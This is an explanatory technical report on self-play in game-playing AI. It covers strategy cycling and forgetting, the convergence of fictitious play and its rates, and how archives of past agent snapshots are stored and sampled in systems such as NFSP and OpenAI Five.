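# Archives of past agents in self-play training: what they stabilise and what they do not

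## Why can an agent trained against its latest self keep cycling?

In self-play, a game-playing agent trains against copies of itself. Arthur Samuel wrote about the method for checkers in the 1950s, and researchers have since used it to build strong programs for backgammon, Go, chess, poker and StarCraft. It needs no library of expert games, and the opponents get stronger as the learner does. In the simplest version, latest-copy self-play, the learner plays only its current self. In some games, such an agent keeps beating its previous version without getting any better, because it is returning to strategies it had already abandoned. Designers commonly respond by keeping frozen copies of earlier versions and using them as opponents.

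### The cycle in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose an agent learning rock-paper-scissors begins by always playing rock. The best answer to rock is paper, so training against its latest copy teaches it to always play paper. The best answer to paper is scissors, and the best answer to scissors is rock, so further training brings the agent back to rock. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an article about the company's StarCraft program, uses the same example and describes such an agent as "chasing its tail".

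In rock-paper-scissors, an agent trained only to beat its latest self might play rock in version 1, paper in version 2, scissors in version 3 and rock again in version 4. Version 4 beats version 3, loses to version 2 and draws with version 1. Every later version also has one win, one loss and one draw against the three before it. Someone who watched only the matches between consecutive versions would see the newer one win every time.

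Game theory supplies the terms for what has gone wrong. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. "Always paper" is a policy; in larger games the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the state of play and puts out a move. An agent may also randomise, and a mixed strategy gives each option a probability, for instance one third each. Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, which means that one side's gain is the other's loss. With a win worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the payoffs to the player choosing from the left-hand column are:

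| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each player, that are all best responses to one another, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose each option a third of the time.

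Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from that point. In a symmetric zero-sum game such as this one, it equals the payoff an opponent gets by playing the best response. Against "always paper", an opponent scores −1 with rock, 0 with paper and 1 with scissors, so the exploitability of "always paper" is 1, the worst possible. Against the uniform mixture, rock scores (0 − 1 + 1)/3 = 0 on average, as do paper and scissors, so the mixture's exploitability is 0. A player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round on average.

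The cycling agent's exploitability is 1 at version 1 and still 1 at version 1,000. Starting the agent close to equilibrium would not help. If the latest copy plays rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each, its exploitability is only 0.01, but the best response to it is to play paper every time, and that policy has an exploitability of 1. The agent would therefore replace a nearly optimal strategy with one of the worst in the game to gain an average of 0.01 points per round against its latest copy.

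### When beating the last version is enough

Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, yet paper beats rock. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) uses a slightly stronger condition, in which every agent has a rating f and the result of a match between v and w is f(v) − f(w). Under that condition, latest-copy self-play is safe, because a version that beats its predecessor must have a higher rating and so also beats everything its predecessor could beat. Playing an equal also helps when, as in the Elo system for chess, the chance of winning flattens out as the gap in ratings widens. The learner then gains almost nothing from playing a much weaker opponent, since it wins whatever it does.

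Self-play relies on this property whether or not the game has it. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they note that few games are purely one or the other. In the cyclic part, every agent's average result against all agents is zero, so an agent that beats some opponents must lose to others. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s scores an average of p − s against rock, s − r against paper and r − p against scissors. These scores always add up to zero, so no policy can beat all three.

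Most games of interest have both transitive and cyclic parts, so an agent may gain general skill while still cycling through strategies. Balduzzi and colleagues expect cycles especially in games where players move at the same time or cannot see everything, such as poker and StarCraft.

Latest-copy self-play nevertheless has a strong record. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaZero only on games that its newest network played against itself. Within 24 hours it reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go, games in which general skill matters a great deal. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) concludes that TD-Gammon, a backgammon program IBM researchers trained by self-play in 1992, was no exception, though the book still lists poker, bridge and StarCraft as open questions for the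 method. The remaining question is when latest-copy self-play fails.

### Cycling in trained networks

Real learners adjust a network a little at a time instead of computing perfect best responses, and these small steps might damp the cycle. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, using ten-round matches of rock-paper-scissors. The agents could see the last three pairs of moves, and the higher total won. They trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They saved a copy after every update, for a total of 100 copies over 12,800 games, and then played 30 matches between each pair of copies.

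Under latest-copy self-play, each copy beat the one just before it, but results against older copies swung between winning and losing. If training had brought steady improvement, each copy would have beaten all the earlier ones and lost to all the later ones. An agent that trained against its entire history came close to that pattern and beat most of its earlier versions. The published results come from a single training run per method, which Hernandez and colleagues call representative of many. They also warn that results from one small two-player game may not generalise to larger games.

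Besides single agents, they compared whole sets of saved copies, letting each side play the best mixture it could form from its own set. Unexpectedly, the run trained against its latest copy did no worse on this measure than the run trained on its full history, and for part of the training it did better. Their explanation is that the cycling agent had passed through rock, paper and scissors early on, and that almost any policy in the game is a blend of those three. The latest version was easy to beat, but the earlier versions could be combined into a sound strategy, which is a large part of the case for keeping them. Fictitious play, a rule from 1951, also uses earlier behaviour by responding to the average of all the opponent's past play.

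### Forgetting

An agent can also forget, meaning that it loses the ability to beat an opponent it once beat. This can happen regardless of the game's structure, because a neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights. Each update changes those weights to improve results against the current opponents, and nothing in the update protects skills that current play does not use. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the broader term for this failure in any network that learns one thing after another.

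Forgetting can happen without a cycle, or even an opponent. *ASH* (2026) describes it as the case of an agent that can get through the late stages of an environment but can no longer manage the early ones. The paper tested for this in the video game Pokémon Emerald by sending the final version of its agent back to the beginning. The agent moved through the early milestones faster than it had while learning them, so this kind of training can cause forgetting but does not always do so. Forgetting did occur in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), which trained wind-farm controllers against an adversary that tampers with sensor readings. By the ninth round of training, one controller had effectively lost the ability to run the turbines when the adversary was absent. This loss involved no rock-paper-scissors relation, because ordinary operation is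 not a strategy that defeats an opponent.

Self-play makes forgetting more likely because the agent faces such a narrow range of opponents. A few strategies are enough to defeat its previous version, and it stops using the skills it needs against everybody else. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's account of its agents for the team game Dota 2, calls this "strategy collapse". To avoid it, OpenAI had the agents play a fifth of their games against past versions.

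Forgetting and cycling can look the same in a record of match results. When the rock-paper-scissors agent switches from paper to scissors, it stops beating rock, as it would if it had forgotten how. But an agent with perfect memory would make the same switch, because scissors beats paper, and a bigger network would not prevent it. More capacity or regular practice against the old opponent can fix forgetting, because one policy could in principle have kept both skills. Cycling stops only when the agent trains against a mixture of opponents instead of its latest copy.

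Many authors do not separate cycling from forgetting. DeepMind's article calls forgetting the most salient drawback of self-play and says that it can create a cycle, but its example is rock-paper-scissors, a game that can produce cycles without any forgetting. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, likewise describes cycles in which agents may forget how to play against earlier versions. The two are easy to confuse because training against old versions can help with both. Work on competitive evolution, in which populations of programs evolve against each other, tends to distinguish them more carefully. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) lists cyclic dynamics and forgetting as separate problems, as does *AgilePE* (2026), a study of pursuing and evading drones, in its list of problems with naive self-play.

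Strategic drift is change in strategy that is driven by the current opponents and brings no lasting improvement. The term covers both cycling and forgetting, so it is especially useful when the cause is unknown. *PillagerBench* (2025) contains a probable example, in which a language-model agent played team games in Minecraft against an identical copy of itself. Every five episodes, the researchers tested it against a fixed set of built-in opponents. In one game, where the opponent's strategy has little effect on a team's own objectives, the agent's average points difference improved from −8 to −1.8 over 15 episodes. In another, where teams can sabotage each other, it fell from 3 to −5.2 over 20 episodes. The researchers conclude that the agent had fitted itself to its own style of play. The figures are rough, since they come from three repetitions with one test episode per opponent, and they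 cannot show whether the agent was cycling or losing skills.

Self-play can also stall without drifting. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that progress may stop even in a transitive game if the learner settles into a local optimum, where every small change makes it worse, or if its network cannot represent a better strategy. Training against old opponents would not obviously solve either problem.

### Snapshots and their uses

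A snapshot is a copy of a policy saved at one point in training. It can still play, but it no longer learns. An archive is the collection of snapshots the designers keep for later use. They can use a snapshot in five ways.

A past agent can serve as an opponent during training, as in *ShuttleArena* (2026), where a simulated badminton player meets earlier versions of itself so that it forgets less. It can also provide a fixed standard for measuring newer versions. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, adopted a new network only if that network beat the best earlier one by a margin of 55%. In a cooperative game, a past agent can act as a teammate so that the learner does not come to depend on the habits of its latest copy. Its weights can also be the starting point for a new round of training, which Zhang and colleagues describe as more common in self-play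 than starting from random weights. Finally, a past agent can serve as a fixed reference policy, with the learner penalised for departing from it. DeepMind did something similar with AlphaStar when it kept pulling the program towards human strategies during self-play.

A saved snapshot can serve as an opponent, which changes what the learner learns, or as an examiner, which doesn't train the learner directly but may decide which version survives. Selecting between versions requires a fixed standard, because scores earned against a changing set of opponents aren't comparable. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) therefore scores every candidate in an evolving population partly against a retained "marker" individual, which is replaced only when set conditions hold. If one snapshot serves as both opponent and examiner, the agent may learn to beat that snapshot and little else.

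## What does answering the whole past guarantee?

In fictitious play, each player plays a best response to the average of all the opponent's past play. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies provably approach a Nash equilibrium, though convergence can be very slow. This guarantee does not cover the players' current moves.

### Brown's rule

George W. Brown described fictitious play in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation and published it in 1951 as a way to solve zero-sum games. Let A be the payoff matrix, so that the entry in row i and column j is the amount the column player pays the row player when they choose i and j. The vector x counts how often the row player has chosen each row so far, and y counts the column player's choices in the same way. Both start at zero. In every round the players make two updates at the same time:

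- The row player picks a row i where Ay is largest and adds 1 to entry i of x.
- The column player picks a column j where Aᵀx is smallest and adds 1 to entry j of y. (Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped.)

Entry i of Ay is the total payoff that row i would have earned against all the column player's moves so far. Dividing it by t, the number of rounds so far, gives row i's average payoff against the mixed strategy y/t. The row with the largest total is therefore a best response to the column player's average play. If several rows tie, a tie-breaking rule picks one.

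Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, write the same update as a running average. The new average is t/(t+1) times the old one plus 1/(t+1) times the new best response. The hundredth move therefore shifts the average by only 1%.

Berger (2005) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that the players in Brown's own version updated in turn, so the second player could take the first player's newest move into account. Later authors mostly switched to simultaneous updates, which treat the two players alike.

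Suppose two players apply the rule to rock-paper-scissors, starting from zero and breaking ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. They always choose the same move, so we need only one set of counts, and the run matches that of a single agent answering its own history. The table gives the totals after each round. Both players next choose the move with the largest total, and exploitability is that total divided by the number of rounds.

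| Round | Move | Counts (rock, paper, scissors) | Totals against the past (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −2, 0, 2 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −1, 2 | 0.33 |
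| 7 | Scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0, −2, 2 | 0.29 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 1, −3, 2 | 0.25 |
| 9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2, −4, 2 | 0.22 |
| 10 | Rock | 2, 3, 5 | 2, −3, 1 | 0.20 |
| 11 | Rock | 3, 3, 5 | 2, −2, 0 | 0.18 |
| 12 | Rock | 4, 3, 5 | 2, −1, −1 | 0.17 |

An agent answering only its latest copy would switch moves every round. Here the agent repeats a move until it has shifted the average far enough for another move to score better. The average becomes harder to exploit over time, though not in every round, as the jump after round 4 shows.

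### Robinson's theorem

The usual measure of progress is the duality gap. For a row strategy p and a column strategy q, it is

Gap(p, q) = max over i of (Aq)ᵢ − min over j of (Aᵀp)ⱼ.

The first term is the most any row can earn against q, and the second is the least p can earn against any column. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when p and q form a Nash equilibrium. In a symmetric game where both players have the same average, the gap is twice the exploitability of that average, so the gap after round 12 in the table is 0.33.

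Brown conjectured that the gap between the average strategies shrinks to zero. Robinson (1951) proved it in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* for every finite two-player zero-sum game. Her theorem holds no matter how the players break ties and whether they update together or in turn. Updating in turn appeared to converge faster in numerical examples.

Her proof is by induction on the size of the game. She cuts the run into long blocks of equal length and tracks the accumulated gap, which is the gap multiplied by the number of rounds. In some blocks, at least one row or column is never a best response, so play there is also a valid run of a smaller game without that row or column. The induction assumes that the theorem holds for smaller games, so the accumulated gap grows by less than ε/2 per round in these blocks, where ε is any small number chosen in advance.

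In the remaining blocks, every row and column is a best response at some point. No total can change in one round by more than the largest payoff in the matrix, so all the totals are close together by the end of the block. The accumulated gap is then at most four times the largest payoff times the length of the block, no matter how many rounds came earlier. After the last block of this kind, the accumulated gap grows by less than ε/2 per round, so the average gap per round falls below ε after enough rounds.

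The theorem puts the averages close to the set of equilibria, which may contain more than one point. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, shows that in some games with many equilibria the average never settles on any of them, whatever the tie-breaking rule. One of Moon's constructions gives the row player these payoffs:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
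| Top | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

Any mixture that plays Top between a quarter and three quarters of the time is an equilibrium strategy for the row player. While the row player's average is in that range, the column player's best response is Right. Right gives the row player the same payoff on both rows, so the row player has no reason to switch and keeps repeating one row until the average leaves the range at the other end. The column player then plays Left or Middle a few times, which makes the row player switch rows. The average swings back and forth forever, even though the gap goes to zero, and each crossing takes about twice as many rounds as all the play before it. In rock-paper-scissors the average does settle, because the game has only one equilibrium.

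### The average converges and the latest move does not

The moves themselves converge only in special cases. Berger notes that if they converge, both players must repeat the same moves from some round on, and those moves form an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Rock-paper-scissors has no such equilibrium, so the players never stop switching.

The switches do become rarer. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives exact formulas for the run in the table. After 9k² rounds, for any positive whole number k, the counts are 3k² − 2k for rock, 3k² for paper and 3k² + 2k for scissors. The players then choose rock for the next 6k + 1 rounds, paper for the next 6k + 3 and scissors for the next 6k + 5. After 900 rounds (k = 10), the counts are 280, 300 and 320, and the average has an exploitability of 0.022. After 90,000 rounds (k = 100), they are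 29,800, 30,000 and 30,200, and exploitability has fallen to 0.0022. But the next 601 moves are all rock, and an opponent who knew this would win every one of those rounds by playing paper.

The exploitability of the latest move is therefore 1 at every stage, the same as under latest-copy self-play. To benefit from the theorem, a player has to play the average of its past moves, for example by picking a past round at random and repeating the move from that round.

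Averaging alone would not be enough. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, an agent that cycles by answering its latest copy also plays each move a third of the time, so its average is an equilibrium too, but only because the payoffs are equal. If rock's win over scissors is worth 2 instead of 1, the only equilibrium is to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. The best responses to single moves are unchanged, so the cycling agent still plays each move equally often. Against that average, always playing rock earns (0 − 1 + 2)/3 = 1/3 per round, however long the cycle continues. Under fictitious play, Robinson's theorem guarantees that the average approaches the equilibrium proportions.

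The only problem with the cycling agent here is the equal weighting of its saved copies. The best mixture of those copies would do well, as in the experiment by Hernandez and colleagues.

### How many rounds does it take?

Robinson proved that the gap goes to zero, but not how fast. In 1958, Shapiro used her argument to show that, for a matrix with m rows and n columns, the gap after t rounds is at most a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)). For rock-paper-scissors, this bound is proportional to t^(−1/4), so a tenfold reduction in the gap could take 10,000 times as many rounds. In the actual run, it took only 100 times as many, from 900 rounds to 90,000.

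In Wang's formulas, each lap through rock, paper and scissors raises the largest total by 2, but lap k takes 18k + 9 rounds. After k laps, the largest total is about 2k and the number of rounds, t, is about 9k², so their ratio falls in proportion to 1/k, and therefore to 1/√t.

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/2) or better in every zero-sum game. This was plausible because many other learning rules achieve that rate, including a close relative of fictitious play that adds random noise to the totals, and a continuous-time version of fictitious play reaches the faster rate of 1/t. Even so, the conjecture remained open for more than fifty years.

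Daskalakis and Pan (2014) refuted the strong form of Karlin's conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*. In their game, both players choose a number from 1 to n, and the row player wins 1 if the numbers match. Best responses often tie in this game, and the strong form allows ties to be broken in any way, so Daskalakis and Pan broke them to keep the gap large. With three numbers, the players periodically spend long stretches using only two of them, and the slow progress of this smaller game adds to the gap in the larger one. When the construction is repeated with more numbers, the gap shrinks at a rate of t^(−1/n).

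This result depends on ties being broken in the most harmful way possible, which ordinary players do not do, so Karlin's t^(−1/2) rate could still hold for them. Daskalakis and Pan's own simulations suggested that it holds when players break ties at random. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved in 2021 that it holds in the matching game when players break ties by a fixed order of preference.

Wang constructed a 10-by-10 game in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3), even though no ties occur after the first move. Nine of the ten actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors. The players stay in one copy for a long stretch, then move to the next, and payoffs between the copies cancel much of the earlier progress. Each stretch therefore raises the largest total about as much as a fresh run would. The q-th stretch lasts on the order of q² rounds and adds on the order of q to the largest total.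 After q stretches, the rounds add up to order q³ and the largest total to order q², so the total divided by the number of rounds shrinks as 1/q, or t^(−1/3). The players use the tenth action only in the first round, where it sets starting totals that prevent later ties.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (November 2026) showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that this slowing has no limit. For every whole number k from 2 up, they construct a game in which the gap shrinks at a rate of exactly order t^(−1/k). After each player's prescribed first move, every best response is unique, so no tie-breaking rule could speed up convergence. They developed the proof partly in exchanges with ChatGPT and Gemini, and it has been checked by computer in the proof language Lean.

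The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and enlarges the game one step at a time. Each step keeps the previous game and adds an action that becomes the best response only after a long stretch of the old game has ended. Play then moves to a group of new "reset" actions, which restore the differences between the old totals to an earlier pattern but leave the totals higher. The players then repeat much of the same slow stretch. In a game of order k, the largest total grows like q^(k−1) over q stretches while the number of rounds grows like q^k, which gives the rate.

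A rate of t^(−1/k) means that a tenfold smaller gap takes about 10^k times as many rounds:

| k | Actions per player | Gap shrinks as | Rounds needed for a tenfold smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | t^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| 3 | 11 | t^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| 4 | 20 | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as many |
| 8 | 76 | t^(−1/8) | 100,000,000 times as many |

Mathematicians designed these worst cases, and they do not show that poker or StarCraft behaves this way. The t^(−1/2) rate holds for versions of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, provided both players start and break ties the same way. Abernethy and colleagues leave open which other games share it. But the worst cases rule out any general guarantee that "the gap shrinks at least as fast as t to some fixed negative power", because a large enough k always violates it.

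Part of the slowness comes from giving every past move equal weight. Markakis and Santorinaios instead choose the weight of each new best response to make the gap as small as possible. In rock-paper-scissors this can get stuck when two best responses tie and the best weight is zero, so they require a small minimum weight. The gap then shrinks as a game-dependent constant times 1/t, so a tenfold smaller gap takes only about ten times as many rounds. The method needs the whole payoff matrix to compute the gap, which is easy for small games but impossible for most large ones.

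In a matrix game, a round takes almost no computation, since finding a best response means picking the largest of a few totals. When the players are neural networks, each best response requires a separate training run, so even a hundredfold increase in rounds is hard to carry out. The theorem also requires the game to be zero-sum. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley published a game with three moves per player that is not zero-sum and in which the averages never converge.

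### Small steps in the disc game

Brown's rule jumps straight to a best response, however far it is from the previous move, whereas most learning agents improve their policy in small steps. The disc game shows how much this matters. Each strategy is a point in the plane, and a player at x = (x₁, x₂) facing an opponent at y = (y₁, y₂) receives

x₁y₂ − x₂y₁.

Here x and y are now positions instead of counts. A player beats any opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. For given distances from the centre, its payoff is largest when the opponent is a quarter turn anticlockwise. A player at the centre draws with everyone. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) shows that a change of coordinates turns any symmetric zero-sum matrix game into a sum of disc games. Rock-paper-scissors needs only one disc game, with the equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors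 at the centre.

The calculations below are new to this report, except the one credited to Lechon-Alonso and colleagues. First, suppose strategies must lie within distance 1 of the centre and a player follows fictitious play. Payoffs are linear, so playing a random past position earns the same on average as playing the average position. A position's exploitability is its distance from the centre, and the best response to it is the point on the edge a quarter turn clockwise.

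We can add up all past moves as arrows. Each new arrow has length 1 and is at a right angle to the sum so far, so by Pythagoras the squared length of the sum grows by exactly 1 per round. After t rounds the sum has length √t, and the average is √t/t = 1/√t from the centre. The average therefore approaches equilibrium at Karlin's rate, but every individual move is on the edge, where exploitability is 1.

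A gradient learner takes small steps in the direction that improves its payoff fastest. Against an opponent at y, that direction is (y₂, −y₁), which is y rotated 90° clockwise. If the opponent is the learner's latest copy, the learner always moves at a right angle to its own position, so it travels around a circle and its exploitability never changes. This holds for infinitely small steps, but a step of size η multiplies the learner's distance from the centre by √(1 + η²), so the learner slowly spirals outward.

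One might expect the learner to do better against an average of its past. Let m be a running average that moves towards the current position at rate a, which I call the memory rate; a higher rate means a shorter memory. The equations are

dx/dt = (m₂, −m₁) and dm/dt = a(x − m).

Treating each point as a complex number, x₁ + ix₂ and m₁ + im₂, gives solutions of the form e^(λt), where λ satisfies

λ² + aλ + ia = 0.

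With a = 1, the two roots are about 0.30 − 0.62i and −1.30 + 0.62i. The first has a positive real part, so the learner spirals outwards. Its distance from the centre doubles about every 2.3 units of time and grows about twentyfold with each full turn. The running average spirals outwards with it. Changing the memory does not stop the spiral, because the growth rate is positive for every positive a. For example, it is 0.18 with a = 0.1 and 0.10 with a = 10. As a becomes very large, the average follows the learner more closely and the motion approaches the circle of latest-copy self-play.

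The learner spirals outwards because the average lags behind it. It would stay on the circle if it moved in the direction a quarter turn ahead of its own position, but a quarter turn ahead of the average's position points partly outwards. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues solved the case in which the average weights the whole past equally, and found that the learner still spirals outwards. The spiral's growth slows because the angle the learner has turned increases only with the square root of time.

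Real strategy spaces have limits, since no player can choose rock more than 100% of the time. Suppose again that positions must lie within distance 1 of the centre, and that a learner at the edge slides along it when its next step would lead outside. The growth stops, but the learner keeps circling at the edge. With a fixed memory rate of 1, the running average also circles, staying about 0.83 from the equilibrium at the centre. If the average weights the whole past equally, its distance from the centre shrinks as roughly 1.14 × t^(−1/3), while the learner circles more and more slowly.

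With the limits, the average therefore approaches equilibrium in this game, but only when the learner keeps its full history, and more slowly than the 1/√t rate that full best responses achieve. Robinson's theorem doesn't cover either of these gradient learners because it assumes a full best response in every round. In both cases the latest position is maximally exploitable, so a designer who wanted the near-equilibrium strategy would have to save the earlier positions and play their average.

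## How are past selves stored and sampled when the agent is a neural network?

In a matrix game, fictitious play needs only a running count of past moves. A neural network has no such count, because its behaviour depends on weights that change with every update. Researchers have instead approximated the average of past play by training another network to imitate it, or by saving snapshots of the learner and drawing one as the opponent for each game.

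### Averaging strategies in games with many decisions

A hand of poker involves a series of decisions. Brown's rule still applies if each row of the payoff matrix is a complete plan for every situation the player might face, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. In *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015) instead stored a probability for each action at each decision.

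An average of past strategies should weight each one, at every decision, by how often it reaches that decision. Suppose one past strategy always reaches a certain decision and then bets, while another reaches it in a tenth of its games and then checks. If a player uses each strategy for 1,000 games, the decision comes up 1,100 times and the player bets 1,000 times. The average strategy bets there with probability 91%, rather than the 50% an unweighted average would give. Heinrich and colleagues proved that fictitious play with these weights is equivalent to fictitious play over complete plans, so it converges in the same games. In five runs on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, it reliably came much closer to equilibrium than an older rule without the weights.

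This exact method has to process every state of the game in every round. Fictitious self-play (FSP), from the same paper, learns from sampled games instead. Each agent uses reinforcement learning to approximate a best response to its opponents' average strategy, and supervised learning to model the average of its own past best responses. The best responses may be inexact, as long as their errors shrink to zero over time. Each round can start from the previous best response, which is still nearly right because the opponents' average strategy has barely changed. Heinrich and colleagues left open whether a fixed amount of computation per round is enough to guarantee convergence.

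FSP was tested on the last betting round of limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10 million states. A player can tell apart only about 4,000 situations because the opponent's cards are hidden. With realistic beliefs about those cards, FSP reached an exploitability of 0.11 in 30 seconds, while the exact method was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. (Exploitability here is the sum of what both players could gain, as in the duality gap.) In six-card Leduc hold'em, where visiting every state takes little computation, the exact method clearly did better.

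### Two networks and a reservoir

Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) carries the same idea over to neural networks. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, gave each agent a best-response network, an average-policy network and a memory for each. In Leduc hold'em, an agent worked as follows:

1. Before each game, it chose the best-response network with probability 0.1 and the average-policy network otherwise.
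2. It stored every move, with the reward and the next situation, in a memory of the 200,000 most recent moves.
3. If it was using the best-response network, it also stored the situation and its chosen action in a second memory, with room for 2 million moves.
4. It trained the best-response network on the first memory to estimate how much each action would earn.
5. It trained the average-policy network on the second memory to predict which action it had chosen.

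The second memory is a reservoir that holds 2 million moves. Once it is full, the agent stores the nth move with probability 2 million divided by n, overwriting a randomly chosen old one. After 20 million moves, each has the same 10% chance of being in memory. The average-policy network therefore trains on an even sample of the agent's past best responses, much as Brown's rule gives every past move equal weight.

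The probability of 0.1 in the first step is the mixing parameter. At zero, the agent would never play its best responses, so it would have no new moves to add to the average. At high values, its opponents mostly face its latest best response instead of its average. When Heinrich and Silver raised the parameter to 0.5, progress levelled off early.

With the original settings, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, which the exact method typically needs about 1,000 rounds to match. The reservoir was essential, because learning diverged when the agent kept only a sliding window of its recent best responses. Heinrich and Silver also trained agents that always played their best-response network while a second network passively recorded their average behaviour, and neither the agents nor their recorded averages approached equilibrium. This result fits the rock-paper-scissors example with unequal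 payoffs, in which an agent that responds only to its latest copy has an exploitable average.

In full limit Texas hold'em, NFSP lost to the three best programs from a 2014 computer poker competition by 52.1, 17.4 and 13.6 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand, with margins of error of about 9. A player who always folds loses 750, and experts typically win 40 to 60 in high-stakes online games, so NFSP was close to the best programs without any built-in poker knowledge. This version of NFSP always took the average-policy network's most probable action. The theory supports playing the unmodified average policy, but that did worse against one of the three programs, at about −50 instead of −20. Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization later outperformed NFSP in a simplified form of hold'em.

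NFSP condenses the whole past into one network of fixed size. This requires a large memory (30 million moves for hold'em) and training a second network, and it introduces some imitation error. The designer also cannot select a particular past self, for instance to give the learner more practice against one that still beats it.

### Whole snapshots as opponents

Snapshots make it simple to average past policies. If the designer draws one at random before each game and uses it for the whole game, the learner faces the exact average of the saved policies, correctly weighted at every decision. Robinson's theorem still does not apply, because the learner usually improves in small steps and designers usually deploy its latest version.

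Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, tested how old an agent's training opponents should be. They first trained pairs of simulated four-legged "ants" to race past each other, each against the other's latest version. One ant became better early in training and the other never caught up. Training was more stable when each ant faced randomly chosen older versions of its rival.

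They then trained ants and humanoids by self-play in a sumo contest, where a player wins by knocking the other down or out of the ring. At iteration v, they drew the opponent evenly from versions δv to v. Setting δ to 1 gives latest-copy self-play, and setting it to 0 gives the whole history. They trained one agent per setting and played the four against one another at regular points late in training, with 800 games per pairing each time. Draws account for the rest of each total:

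| Opponents during training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Last fifth of training (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Last half of training (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against only the latest copy gave the lowest win rate for both bodies, but the best alternative differed between them. For the ant, only sampling from the whole history was clearly better. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps and teaches the learner nothing. Some of the differences in win rate may be due to chance, since there was only one agent per setting.

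They also found that an agent could overfit to its own line of opponents after long training. A single agent's archive contains only the strategies found in its own training run. To counter this, they trained three policies together and drew opponents from the current and past versions of all three. For humanoids, the best policy trained this way clearly beat the best of three trained separately, while for ants the two methods did about equally well.

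OpenAI used snapshots on a much larger scale for OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 system, which beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the rule for choosing opponents in the fifth of training games that the system played against past versions. Each version i has a score qᵢ, and the system draws it with probability pᵢ proportional to e^(qᵢ). Every 10 iterations, the current version joins the pool with a score equal to the highest already there. When the learner beats version i, the score changes as follows, where N is the number of past versions:

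qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01/(N pᵢ).

When the learner loses, the score stays the same.

Dividing by pᵢ corrects for the learner playing some versions more often than others. A version that is twice as likely to come up loses half as much score per defeat. On average, a version's score falls by 0.01wᵢ/N per game against the pool, where wᵢ is the learner's win rate against it. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 versions, and the learner beats one of them 90% of the time and another 50% of the time. After a million games against the pool, their scores have fallen by about 9 and 5. If the scores started equal, the harder opponent is now about 55 (e⁴) times as likely to come up as the easier one.

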